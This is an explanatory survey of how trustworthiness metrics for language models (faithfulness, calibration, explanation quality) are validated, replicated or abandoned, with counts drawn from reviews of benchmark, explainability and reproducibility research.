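# How often trustworthiness metrics for language models are validated or abandoned

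## What trustworthiness metrics measure and what would validate them

A trustworthiness metric is a procedure for scoring a language model, from its behaviour or the numbers inside it, on some property that affects whether people should rely on it. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write answers, summaries and explanations. Researchers have proposed many trustworthiness metrics since 2019, and later work has treated them very unevenly.

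A benchmark pairs a dataset with a metric, which is a way of scoring the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the mathematics benchmark GSM8K as an example. GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its task is a set of grade-school word problems, and its metric counts an answer as right if it exactly matches the known solution. Exact matching is easy to defend here because every problem has a known solution. Most trustworthiness metrics have no known solution to compare answers against, which causes many of their problems.

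### Three families

Faithfulness metrics score how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's answer. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application and gives low income as the reason. A tester can delete the income line and run the application again. If the model still rejects it with the same confidence, income probably did not drive the decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes two scores that DeYoung and colleagues based on this idea in 2020. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's confidence drops when the tester removes the words that the explanation highlights. Sufficiency is how well the model's prediction holds when the tester keeps only those words.

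Calibration metrics compare a model's confidence with its accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, when it attaches 70 per cent confidence to a hundred answers, it gets seventy right. The usual score, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

Explanation metrics, the third family, measure how well an explanation serves its reader. For example, a model might give a fact-checker its verdict on a politician's claim and a paragraph of reasons. Raters can grade the paragraph for clarity. A more demanding test compares how many of the model's mistakes are caught by fact-checkers who see the paragraph and by those who do not. In much recent work, the raters are replaced by an LLM judge, a second language model that scores the first one's output.

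### Faithful to what?

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definition of faithfulness, which is that an explanation accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction. It separates this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. In the paper's example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a sensible-looking reason, and assumes the model's prediction was based on that reason. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in that situation.

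An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words that supposedly led to each of its decisions. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they trust the right answers more often and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflects how the system reached its answer. This system would score well on an explanation metric based on user performance, but it should fail a faithfulness metric.

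Researchers who work on summarisation use "faithfulness" for a different property, which is whether the source document supports what the summary says. Factual faithfulness is a clearer name for it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary mentioned "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin", who does not exist, and the "2016 London mayoral election". The year is correct, but it is unfaithful under the paper's definition because the article never mentions it.

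Factual faithfulness is a useful comparison case because people can check a summary against its article phrase by phrase, whereas nobody can check an explanation against a model's reasoning like this. Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators check each of 2,500 article-summary pairs, and the annotators found unsupported content in more than 70 per cent of the single-sentence summaries.

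### From attention maps to written reasoning

The first big dispute of the period was about attention, a component of neural networks that gives each word of the input a weight before the network combines them. By 2019 many researchers were displaying these weights as heat maps and treating them as explanations. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this interpretation in *Attention is not Explanation*. They first compared the weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to small changes in the word. For their main models, which were recurrent networks, the average rank correlation with the gradient ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 depending on the dataset, where 1 means perfect agreement. They then searched for different weights that would leave the prediction unchanged, and very often found them. In one negative film review, the attention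 weights were concentrated on "waste", but shifting them to "was" gave essentially the same prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied six months later in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They rebuilt the networks and got similar classification scores (0.902 on film reviews, for instance, where Jain and Wallace had reported 0.88). They also found the correlation results convincing. They objected to the search for alternative weights because Jain and Wallace had substituted weights one text at a time, without showing that any trained network would produce them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to produce alternative weights, these differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. They then used each set of weights to guide a simpler network. On three of four datasets, the network did much worse with the alternative weights than with the originals. On the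 fourth, hospital notes about anaemia, it did just as well. The two teams had similar numbers and disagreed largely over what an explanation has to be.

Automatic scorers for factual consistency appeared in the same year. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model to detect conflicts between a summary and its source, using examples made by altering source sentences according to fixed rules. From 2022, researchers turned to the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. According to Sun, Lanham and colleagues altered this reasoning in 2023 to see whether the answer changed, while Turpin and colleagues added cues to the question and checked whether the reasoning mentioned them.

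LLM judges spread at about the same time, and Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) that these judges were adopted faster than they were checked. Guo and colleagues had already found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that calibration could get worse even as networks made fewer mistakes. With language models, researchers could also prompt for a confidence figure in words.

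### Why there is no answer key

The obvious way to validate a metric is to compare its scores with the truth. For faithfulness, Jacovi and Goldberg explain that human raters cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with a list of correct answers does not work either, since a faithful explanation of a wrong answer should describe whatever went wrong.

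Test designers therefore fall back on assumptions, and Jacovi and Goldberg found three of them behind the tests of the time:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so the explanations should be similar too.
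- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. Deletion tests like the one on the loan application rest on this.

All of these assumptions can fail. For example, an applicant's income and debts may matter only in combination, in which case deleting one of them reveals little about either. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse the independence assumption. Parcalabescu and Frank go further in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023). They ran the earlier tests on the same models and data and got widely differing results. They argue that all the tests, including their own new one, measure self-consistency (roughly, whether a model's answers and explanations agree) rather than faithfulness.

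Calibration looks easier to validate because a tester can usually find out whether an answer was correct, but the tester cannot see whether a stated confidence of "80 per cent" reflects anything inside the model. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that researchers understand little about how models generate such figures. A figure might come from the probabilities that the model gave to the words of its answer, or from a separate assessment of how well the answer fits the question.

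Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with the probability of the chosen answer on classification tasks across 30 openly available models. Within a given setting, the correlation between the two averaged only 0.135. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the probabilities are themselves imperfect and often miscalibrated, so they can't serve as a standard for judging whether the stated confidence is accurate.

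### Validity and reliability

Social scientists have long worked without answer keys, and AI researchers have borrowed their vocabulary, often from *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019). A construct is a property that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or teacher effectiveness, so researchers infer it from things they can observe. Construct validity is how well the resulting score measures the intended property. Jacobs and Wallach insist that it is a matter of degree, and that the case for it has to draw on several kinds of evidence.

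Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same property. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested this for stated confidence in five small Qwen2.5 models. They asked each model for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five verbal labels, and for a decision to answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for a pass. The correlations between the three pairs of formats were 0.126, −0.069 and 0.247, all below the minimum of 0.60 they had set in advance. In the numerical format, the models stated 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, but they chose to pass in 26.8 per cent of those cases. A respondent who really was 90 per cent sure would expect to gain 0.7 points by answering (0.9 minus 0.2). These models are small and old by the standards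 of late 2026, so the exact correlations may not hold for current ones.

Agreement with another measure helps validate a metric only if the other measure is itself sound. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending and that treats arrests as a proxy for crimes. COMPAS would probably agree well with any other tool that counts arrests, but that agreement would not be evidence about crimes that never led to an arrest. Chehbouni and colleagues describe a similar problem with LLM judges, which early studies validated mainly by correlation with human ratings. In SummEval, a widely used set of such ratings, annotators scored five summaries side by side on a scale from 1 to 5. Later studies had LLM judges score summaries singly or in pairs, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and sometimes with a different definition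 of fluency or none. A high correlation is hard to interpret when the judges and the annotators may have been rating different things.

A metric also needs discriminant validity, which means that its scores should agree with measures of other properties only as far as the properties themselves are related. If a faithfulness score rises steadily with the length of the explanation, it may be measuring length. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports a similar problem in capability testing. When researchers used standard statistical models to extract underlying abilities from collections of benchmark scores, the "abilities" often turned out to be proxies for the language model's size.

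A score has predictive validity if it forecasts relevant outcomes that were not used to compute it. Jacobs and Wallach cite hospital software that used patients' expected care costs as a proxy for their care needs. Black and white patients with comparable expected costs differed in health because unequal access to care had reduced spending on Black patients. A fair test of a faithfulness metric's predictive validity would be whether high-scoring explanations let an auditor predict the model's behaviour on new cases.

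Reliability is only whether a measurement comes out the same when someone repeats it. Jacobs and Wallach recall a respected New York teacher with over 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 under an automated rating system one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability hardly changes that fast, so the rating could not have been measuring it well. A measurement must therefore be reliable to be valid, but reliability is not sufficient, because a bathroom scale that reads five kilos too heavy every morning is consistent and still wrong.

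In a clearer example from outside the three families, Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, asked six models to advise a household on whether to vote for cleaner rivers at various annual tax rates. There is no correct price for a clean river, but support should fall as the tax rises. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered Yes in all 600 first-round trials, including those with a tax of $3,000 a year for five years on an income of $75,000. Its answers were highly repeatable but useless as a measure of what the policy was worth. (Alexander and Kling had not yet tested whether the order of the Yes and No options contributed.) The two newest models passed every theoretical test that could be scored, yet their valuations averaged about four and six times those of human respondents. Alexander and Kling conclude that such tests can establish whether a model's valuations are coherent,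 but not whether they are correct.

It also matters whether a metric lacks validity or reliability. Van der Wal and colleagues point out in *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) that a measure with poor validity may still work for some other property, whereas a measure with poor reliability can rest on a sound theory and need only a better instrument. A field loses this information if it records both simply as failures.

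### What can happen to a metric

Asking whether a metric "held up" runs together several outcomes that need separate evidence.

| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Replicated | Someone obtained the original result again, on the same or on new models and data |
| Validated | Someone produced evidence that the score tracks its intended property, beyond the fact that the score is repeatable |
| Cited | Another publication mentions the metric |
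| Adopted | People other than its authors use it to evaluate something |
| Disused | People have stopped using it, for whatever reason |
| Refuted | Someone produced evidence that it does not measure what its authors claim, whether or not people stop using it |

The attention dispute shows that replication can succeed while researchers still disagree about validity. Some hypothetical cases show how much the other outcomes can differ from one another.

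A metric can be replicable without being valid. If a metric scored an explanation's faithfulness by counting its words, every laboratory could reproduce the results exactly, but the scores would not measure faithfulness, because a long explanation can be completely fabricated.

A metric can be refuted and still be used as widely as before. Suppose a company has reported the same calibration score every quarter for three years, and then a paper shows that a model can earn an excellent score while giving no useful warning of its errors. The company keeps the score because a new one would break the comparison with earlier quarters and because its customers have learned to ask for it.

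A third metric needs the internal probabilities of one particular commercial model. Two years after publication the provider withdraws the model, and nobody runs the metric again. The metric might have been excellent, but no one ever checked, so its disuse isn't evidence that it failed. Citations mislead in the other direction, since a metric can collect three hundred of them in the "related work" sections of papers that never used it.

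Refuting a claim of faithfulness takes particular care. An explanation loses information by simplifying the computation it describes, so, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, the two will always diverge on some inputs. A critic can therefore find a counterexample to practically any explanation method. They want researchers to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input. The same caution seems right for faithfulness metrics, since a systematic failure on the inputs people care about is much stronger evidence against a metric than a single counterexample.

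### What an exact count would take

Measuring how often trustworthiness metrics are validated or abandoned would require a list of every metric ever proposed, including the obscure ones. Compiling such a list is laborious even where the vocabulary is settled. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers narrowed them to 445. A keyword search for faithfulness metrics would do worse. Jacovi and Goldberg found papers discussing faithfulness, or something close to it, under "fidelity", "transparency", "accountability" and "robustness". Searching for "faithfulness" would also return unrelated papers on summarisation.

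The count would also need the same follow-up period for every metric. A metric that appeared in October 2026 has had no time to fall out of use, so including it with metrics from 2019 would make abandonment look rarer than it is.

Reviewers also need coding rules to decide whether expected calibration error with ten groups of answers and with fifteen is one metric or two, whether running a metric once in an appendix counts as adoption, and how much contrary evidence amounts to refutation. Reasonable people will differ on these questions. When two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers for Bean and colleagues, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect, and most of what they coded was probably easier to judge than whether a metric has been refuted. One shortcut is to use citations as a proxy for quality, which Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) expressly declined to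 do in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies on evaluation and safety.

The failure rate depends on the denominator. Suppose researchers have proposed 200 metrics, outsiders have tested 30, and 18 of those failed. Then 60 per cent of the tested metrics failed, but only 9 per cent of the proposed ones are known to have failed, because the other 170 have not been tested. If the outsiders picked metrics they already suspected were flawed, the 60 per cent figure overstates the failure rate among all 200. If they picked the best-known metrics, it could be too high or too low.

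There appears to be no census of how often trustworthiness metrics are validated or abandoned. The available evidence is limited to partial counts, such as reviews of benchmark papers from a few conferences and experiments that run a handful of metrics on the same models. Each count covers a different population, so a percentage from one can't be assumed to hold for the others or for trustworthiness metrics as a whole.

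## How often metrics are tested before publication

Several of these partial counts measure how much evidence of validity new work includes when it first appears. Two cover benchmarks for language models, which are a useful comparison. Most of the others cover research on explanations, and mostly count how often the explanations were tested on people.

### Benchmarks for language models

The largest sample of benchmarks comes from Bean and colleagues, who reviewed 445 conference papers using the same questions for each. Of these papers, 78.2 per cent defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but researchers dispute about half of those definitions ("harmlessness" is typical). Roughly four benchmarks in ten therefore have a definition that most of the field would accept. Only 16.0 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. In the rest,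 a reader can't easily tell whether a two-point lead reflects a better model or a lucky set of questions.

About half of the papers, 53.4 per cent, made some case that their benchmark was valid. A paper could meet this standard just by taking its coding problems from real work, or by suggesting that its design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones had. These are reasons, sometimes good ones, to expect a benchmark to be valid, but they don't test whether it is.

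Actual tests were rarer. The review found that 35.2 per cent of the papers compared their results with those of other benchmarks for similar properties, a first step towards showing convergent validity. Bean and colleagues also give a figure of 31.2 per cent for comparisons with a more realistic setting, but this mostly counts 119 benchmarks that the reviewers judged already realistic. Only 23 papers, about 5 per cent, actually made such a comparison, for example by checking whether scores on medical exam questions match how well a model supports doctors in practice.

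These percentages are also less reliable than they look. When two reviewers independently coded the same papers, they agreed on whether a paper defined the property only 53.7 per cent of the time. Two people answering yes or no at random would agree half the time, so the agreement beyond chance was just 0.07. It was 0.31 on whether a paper argued for validity. Reviewers agreed much more on plain facts, such as whether the benchmark was publicly available (0.94). It is probably fair to say that most papers define the property and about half argue for validity, but neither percentage is accurate to a decimal place.

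Few of these benchmarks resemble trustworthiness metrics. Only 8.1 per cent concerned alignment, and only 32 needed access to the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible answers. Many faithfulness and calibration metrics need this access. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference.

*This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;* (2023) examined 77 papers that proposed tests for social bias and found frequent mismatches between how a test worked and what its authors said it measured. In one test of "ethnic bias", the model fills in the missing place name in a sentence saying that people from that place are pirates. It isn't clear what an unbiased model should answer. A reviewer who checked only whether the test had a stated target and a score could miss this problem.

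### Safety benchmarks

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks for harms such as toxicity, privacy leaks and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). Only 72 of them (34 per cent) fully specified which risks they left out, though many of the others did so partially. The paper calls these "the risks they uncover", but its coding notes make clear that this means risks not covered. Reporting these gaps matters because a developer whose model passes a jailbreak test needs to know whether the test included attempts spread over a long conversation.

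Yu and colleagues also found that 166 benchmarks, or 79 per cent, relied wholly or mainly on binary outcomes, such as whether a model refused a harmful request. A refusal rate doesn't measure how much harm each failure would do or how often real users make such requests. For example, Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, refused 80.6 per cent of one benchmark's requests for sexual content and 84.8 per cent of those involving violence or extremism. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, however, sexual content accounted for 5.93 per cent of queries and violence or extremism for 0.79 per cent. Multiplying the failure rates by these shares gives an estimated exposure of about 1.15 per cent of queries for sexual content and 0.12 per cent for violence or extremism, nearly a tenfold difference. The estimate is crude because real requests differ from benchmark prompts, but a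 difference this large would probably remain even if the figures were considerably off.

A score based on binary outcomes can still be valid. Calibration metrics depend on marking each answer right or wrong, and this is not considered a flaw. It is more telling that only 79 benchmarks (38 per cent) based their definitions or scoring on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Without such a basis, a change in the score is hard to interpret; halving a toxicity score, for example, may not halve the harm that users experience.

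About 94 per cent of the benchmarks acknowledged uncertainty, mostly through disclaimers, which take only a sentence to write. In Bean and colleagues' review, 16.0 per cent of papers used statistics to compare models. The two reviews sampled different papers and counted different things.

Yu and colleagues coded benchmarks in batches until new ones stopped revealing new kinds of problem, at about 160, and then coded 50 more to make sure. This is a sensible way to find out what goes wrong but a weaker way to estimate how often, and they describe their counts as "indicative trends rather than precise measurements".

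### How many explanations were tried on people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for papers on explainable AI, the field that develops ways of making a model's decisions understandable. They found 18,254 papers, then narrowed these to 253 whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "user feedback" or "human evaluation". Three people scored each of the 253 by hand and set aside 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 had evaluated their explanations with people, which is fewer than 1% of the original 18,254.

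Papers that tested with people made up 54 per cent of the relevant papers, or 0.7 per cent of the whole collection. The 54 per cent figure is well founded, and rather damning, because the abstracts of the relevant papers suggested that people had been involved. Some of the 109 papers without human testing had only trained a model on data from humans or compared its output with human labels. Eleven of the 253 papers cited a well-known 2017 article by Miller, Howe and Sonenberg that called for more human testing, but five of the eleven did none.

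The 0.7 per cent is much less reliable. It is accurate only if none of the other 18,001 papers tested anything on people, and nobody read them to check. Suh and colleagues published their exact search. To match, a title or abstract had to contain "human", "user" or a close variant, followed almost immediately by a word such as "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". The list omits "study", so an abstract that mentions a "user study", the usual name for this kind of research, would not match unless it also used one of the other phrases. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a user study with 200 participants, but the search would miss its abstract. It would also miss any paper that described its human testing only in the main text.

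*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey that did use "user study" as a search term, found 97 core papers from five years of nine leading conferences. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (2025), by Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, analysed 607 papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. If all 607 belonged to the collection of 18,254, the share would rise from 0.7 to 3.3 per cent. It could be higher still, because Pičulin and colleagues may also have missed some papers. Nora Smith, one of Suh's co-authors, said in an article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory that deciding whether a paper used human evaluators "gets messy real fast", and that a documented search has to be right the first time.

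The figure is higher for a narrower population. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model recorded user studies in 11 per cent of the papers. In a spot check of only 25 answers, 88 per cent matched the researchers' own. Nauta and colleagues' earlier survey of 300 papers found that one in five evaluated with users, according to Suh and colleagues.

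The share of explanation papers that include a test on people is 0.7, 11 or 20 per cent, depending on which papers count and how reviewers searched for studies. Suh and colleagues anticipated some of this variation and pointed out that even a tenfold error would only raise their figure from 0.7 to 7 per cent. Their broader point, that most papers proposing explanations are published without any test on people, holds for all three figures.

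### What the human studies leave out

Counting any user study as a test is also generous. Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the user studies in their 607 papers were hard to reproduce, did not discuss their limitations, and did little to reflect real users or situations. Most also had no baseline or placebo explanations for comparison.

A baseline group sees the model's answers with no explanation. If fact-checkers in that group catch as many of the model's mistakes as those who see explanations, the explanations didn't help. A placebo explanation, such as randomly highlighted words, looks like a real one but carries no information about the model. If fact-checkers do just as well with the placebo, the benefit came from something other than the explanation's content. Perhaps the highlights made them read more slowly. A study without these controls can't show that the explanation was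 the reason people did well.

Suh and colleagues found cruder problems in the 128 papers they examined. Thirteen omitted the number of participants, and some relied on two or three experts. In many, participants only judged whether the method was explainable, or chose between it and an obviously worse alternative, such as an explanation with grammatical errors. A method can pass such a test without helping anyone understand the model.

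### Whether a faithfulness claim needs people

Suh and colleagues regard human testing as the gold standard for any claim of explainability. They compare an explanation to a signal, because the sender can't assume it has arrived until someone confirms receiving and understanding it. They also point out that a drug company would not sell a new medicine without clinical trials, even if the biology looked sound.

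This argument works well for claims that people will understand an explanation, but much less well for claims that the explanation is faithful, because faithfulness concerns only the relation between the explanation and the model. Of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined, 56 per cent claimed to evaluate faithfulness, while 11 per cent ran user studies. A paper that claimed to evaluate faithfulness but ran no user study may still have tested what it set out to test.

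Human approval can even be misleading. If a lender's model rejects applicants mainly because of their postcode but its explanation cites low income, loan officers may rate the explanation highly, though a working faithfulness metric should give it a low score. Developers who checked the metric against those ratings would conclude that it was broken, and might replace it with one that rewards explanations for sounding plausible.

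An experiment by Baer and colleagues shows how loosely the two properties can be connected. Their 200 participants saw charts of artificial data, each with a highlighted region that supposedly showed what a simulated AI had based its classification on. The researchers had built the AI's decision rule, so they knew the exact region it used and could make the highlighting overlap with it by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. Each participant saw only one level of overlap, practised on 20 charts with feedback, and then predicted the AI's classifications of 20 more without feedback.

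Participants predicted less accurately when explanations were 70 or 55 per cent correct than when they were fully correct. But they did no worse at 55 per cent than at 70, and the comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive. A faithfulness metric should distinguish explanations that are 70 per cent correct from those that are 55 per cent correct, and these results suggest that a test of human performance would not. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted well above chance, and some who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

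Asking participants for their opinions worked worse, because their ratings tracked their actual performance only when the explanations were fully correct. The ratings were therefore least informative when explanations were flawed, which is when a developer would most need them. Baer and colleagues also review earlier studies in which explanations raised people's trust even when they were wrong, and others in which nonsensical explanations lowered it.

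Baer and colleagues instead conclude from their results that researchers should validate faithfulness metrics against human outcomes. This is reasonable, because researchers usually report higher faithfulness scores as if they meant better explanations for users, and the evidence for that is poor. In an earlier study by Colin and colleagues, people learned from heat maps of images and then predicted a model's output. The heat maps' faithfulness scores had no clear link to how well people predicted, and on some datasets higher scores went with worse predictions.

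The disagreement mostly goes away once it is clear what a metric's authors are claiming. If they say that a higher score means users will understand the model better, they need evidence from users, preferably of what users can do rather than what they think of the explanation. If they say only that a higher score means a closer match to the model's reasoning, they need evidence about the model, such as a test on a system whose workings they already know. A human study can't show whether a faithfulness metric measures faithfulness. It can show whether the kind of faithfulness it measures does anyone any good, which is worth knowing but is a separate question. (Baer and colleagues used a simulated classifier and highlighted charts, so their thresholds may not apply to a language model's written explanations.)

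Both sides make exceptions for scientific work. Suh and colleagues accept that explanations meant for scientific discovery may not need broad human testing, because experts can check the discovered principles directly. Moshkovitz and colleagues want much more evaluation with people, but their criticism does not cover research on model internals that aims at scientific understanding.

The 56 per cent is not a validation rate, because the language model that read the papers recorded what they claimed and did not judge whether their methods were sound. And when researchers evaluate a new explanation method with a faithfulness metric, the result is reliable only if the metric is. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that about 17 per cent of the papers, or roughly 105, proposed new evaluation metrics, but they did not count how many of those papers tested whether the metric worked. *Evaluation Cards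 for XAI Metrics* (2026) gives some reason for pessimism. One of the eleven surveys it draws on looked for implementations of the metrics it reviewed and found that many existed only as theory. Their creators may have run them privately, but no implementation was available to outsiders.

### Checks that came later

All these reviews describe papers as published, so they don't count tests that other people ran later. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, shows how much this can leave out. According to Bean and colleagues, its authors did no error analysis. Later researchers sorted models' mistakes on it into types and used the results to improve new models. Others wrote similar problems and found that models did significantly worse on them, probably because the original problems had leaked into the training data. GSM8K got this attention because so many people used it, and an obscure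 metric with the same gaps would probably not have.

Researchers also often publish human tests of a method in a separate paper. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps from 52 publications. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model's decision. In 48.1 per cent of the publications, the user study was the main contribution rather than an addition to a new technique. A reviewer who read only the paper that introduced a method could therefore wrongly record the method as untested on people.

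An outside check may also be inconclusive. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audited published safety benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Some of its comparisons had only 17 to 19 data points, too few to rule out other explanations of the results.

A benchmark may also be valid even if its paper gives no evidence of validity. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes a similar point about 227 papers that used an LLM judge to compare systems. Only 146 of them named the judge and gave the number of test items, but that does not make the conclusions of the other 81 wrong. Likewise, the 46.6 per cent of benchmark papers that offered no case for validity may include some excellent benchmarks, and some of the 53.4 per cent that did offer one will have failed when outsiders tried them. Finding out how many would require tracing each benchmark through the later papers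 that used or tested it, which none of these reviews did.

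## Replicating a metric's results

The most direct way to follow up on a published metric is to repeat the study that introduced it. But researchers use words like "replicate" and "reproduce" for several different exercises, and a metric can pass one and fail another. One team might rerun the original code on the original data to check that it gives the same numbers. Another might run the same test on new models to see whether the pattern still holds. Either team must then compare its results with the original ones and judge whether they support the same conclusion.

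The field has no standard terms for repeating earlier work. Belz, Shimorina and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing*, compared definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" from several sources and found them incompatible. The Association for Computing Machinery had even swapped its definitions of the two. Cohen and colleagues, cited in *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022), offer a more practical scheme. They ask separately whether a repeat reproduces a value, a finding and a conclusion. Suppose a study gives model A a faithfulness score of 0.71 and model B a score of 0.64, and concludes that A's explanations are safer to rely on. A repeat that gives 0.66 and 0.58 has missed both values but reproduced the finding that A scores higher. Rerunning the study can't show whether the scores support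 the conclusion, because that depends on the metric's validity.

### Rerunning the same code

Belz and colleagues examined 34 pairs of papers, each pairing an original study in language processing with an attempt to repeat it under conditions as close to the original as possible. They had 549 scores to compare. In 36 cases the repeat produced no score, for example because the code didn't work. Of the other 513, only 77 matched the original exactly. They report this as 14.03 per cent of the 513, but 77 is 14.03 per cent of all 549 scores and 15.0 per cent of the 513.

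Most of the differences were small. About two-fifths were within 1 per cent of the original score, and about a quarter were larger than 5 per cent. However, 258 of the 436 scores that differed (59.2 per cent) were worse than the original, whereas random variation alone would make about half of them worse. Belz and colleagues say the reason is unclear. One possible reason is that authors tend to publish their better runs, so a new run usually scores lower.

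The rate also depends on which papers people try to repeat. Wieling and colleagues randomly picked ten papers whose code and data were available, and had one master's student try to repeat them within eight hours. Of 120 scores, 60 matched exactly and 26 attempts failed. The review summarises these scores in the same table as the others, so they probably account for 60 of its 77 exact matches. If so, only 17 of the remaining 429 scores (4 per cent) matched exactly.

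An exact match is a strict standard, and a close result is good enough for many purposes. When students retrained published systems for *NLP Reproducibility For All* (2023), their accuracy came close to the published figures on average, whatever their level of experience. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) recommends measuring how close the scores are, partly because people often disagree about whether two sets of results support the same conclusion. In one organised effort, four teams repeated the same study of automatic essay scoring and found similarly large deviations from its results, but only one team called its reproduction unsuccessful.

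Rerunning a metric also requires knowing which version the original paper used. Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, surveyed 102 papers on text generation from two 2023 conferences. About seven in ten papers released code, but they gave no implementation details for 57 per cent of the metrics used at one conference and 66 per cent at the other. Even BLEU, a very common score for machine translation, comes in several versions whose scores can't be compared. These metrics mostly measure text quality rather than trustworthiness, but someone rerunning a faithfulness metric would face the same problem.

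### Repeating human evaluations

Some of the most carefully controlled reproductions come from ReproHum, a project in which laboratories repeat studies that had people rate computer-generated text. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports its latest results. The organisers selected 21 experiments for the current batch, each covering one quality (such as readability) on one dataset, and planned for two laboratories to repeat each experiment without consulting each other. The original authors had agreed to take part and supplied detailed information. Studies whose authors never reply to emails are probably harder to reproduce, so these results may overstate how reproducible the field's studies are.

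The organisers compare scores by taking the spread of the original and repeated values as a percentage of their average, with a correction for small samples. They call a result of up to about 10% good, 10% to 30% medium, and anything higher poor. Of the 26 evaluations that laboratories repeated between 2023 and 2025, 8 had good reproducibility, 13 medium and 5 poor.

Rankings can stay the same even when scores change. In one experiment, people rated the readability of questions and answers about children's stories on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings for three sources of questions were 4.95, 4.71 and 4.08 in the original experiment and 4.38, 3.85 and 3.14 in the repeat. Each fell by more than half a point, but their order didn't change. In five of the eight reproductions submitted in 2025, every pair of systems kept its original order.

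In another experiment, two people checked scientific definitions for errors. The original study found errors in 16, 33 and 67 per cent of three systems' definitions; the repeat found them in 57, 51 and 54 per cent. The first system's clear lead disappeared in the repeat, where the results were too similar to favour any of the three. Evaluations with more raters generally reproduced better.

Belz and colleagues describe the 2025 edition of ReproNLP as probably the last, and there seem to be no results from 2026. The large reproduction efforts of 2026 cover machine learning in general and rely on AI agents. Hugging Face (2026), a platform for sharing AI models, ran an open challenge from 15 July to 2 August to reproduce papers from the machine learning conference ICML. Participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers, according to a summary of Abid, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200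 papers from ICML*. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51 per cent of the papers and counted 266 (12 per cent) as fully reproduced. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers.

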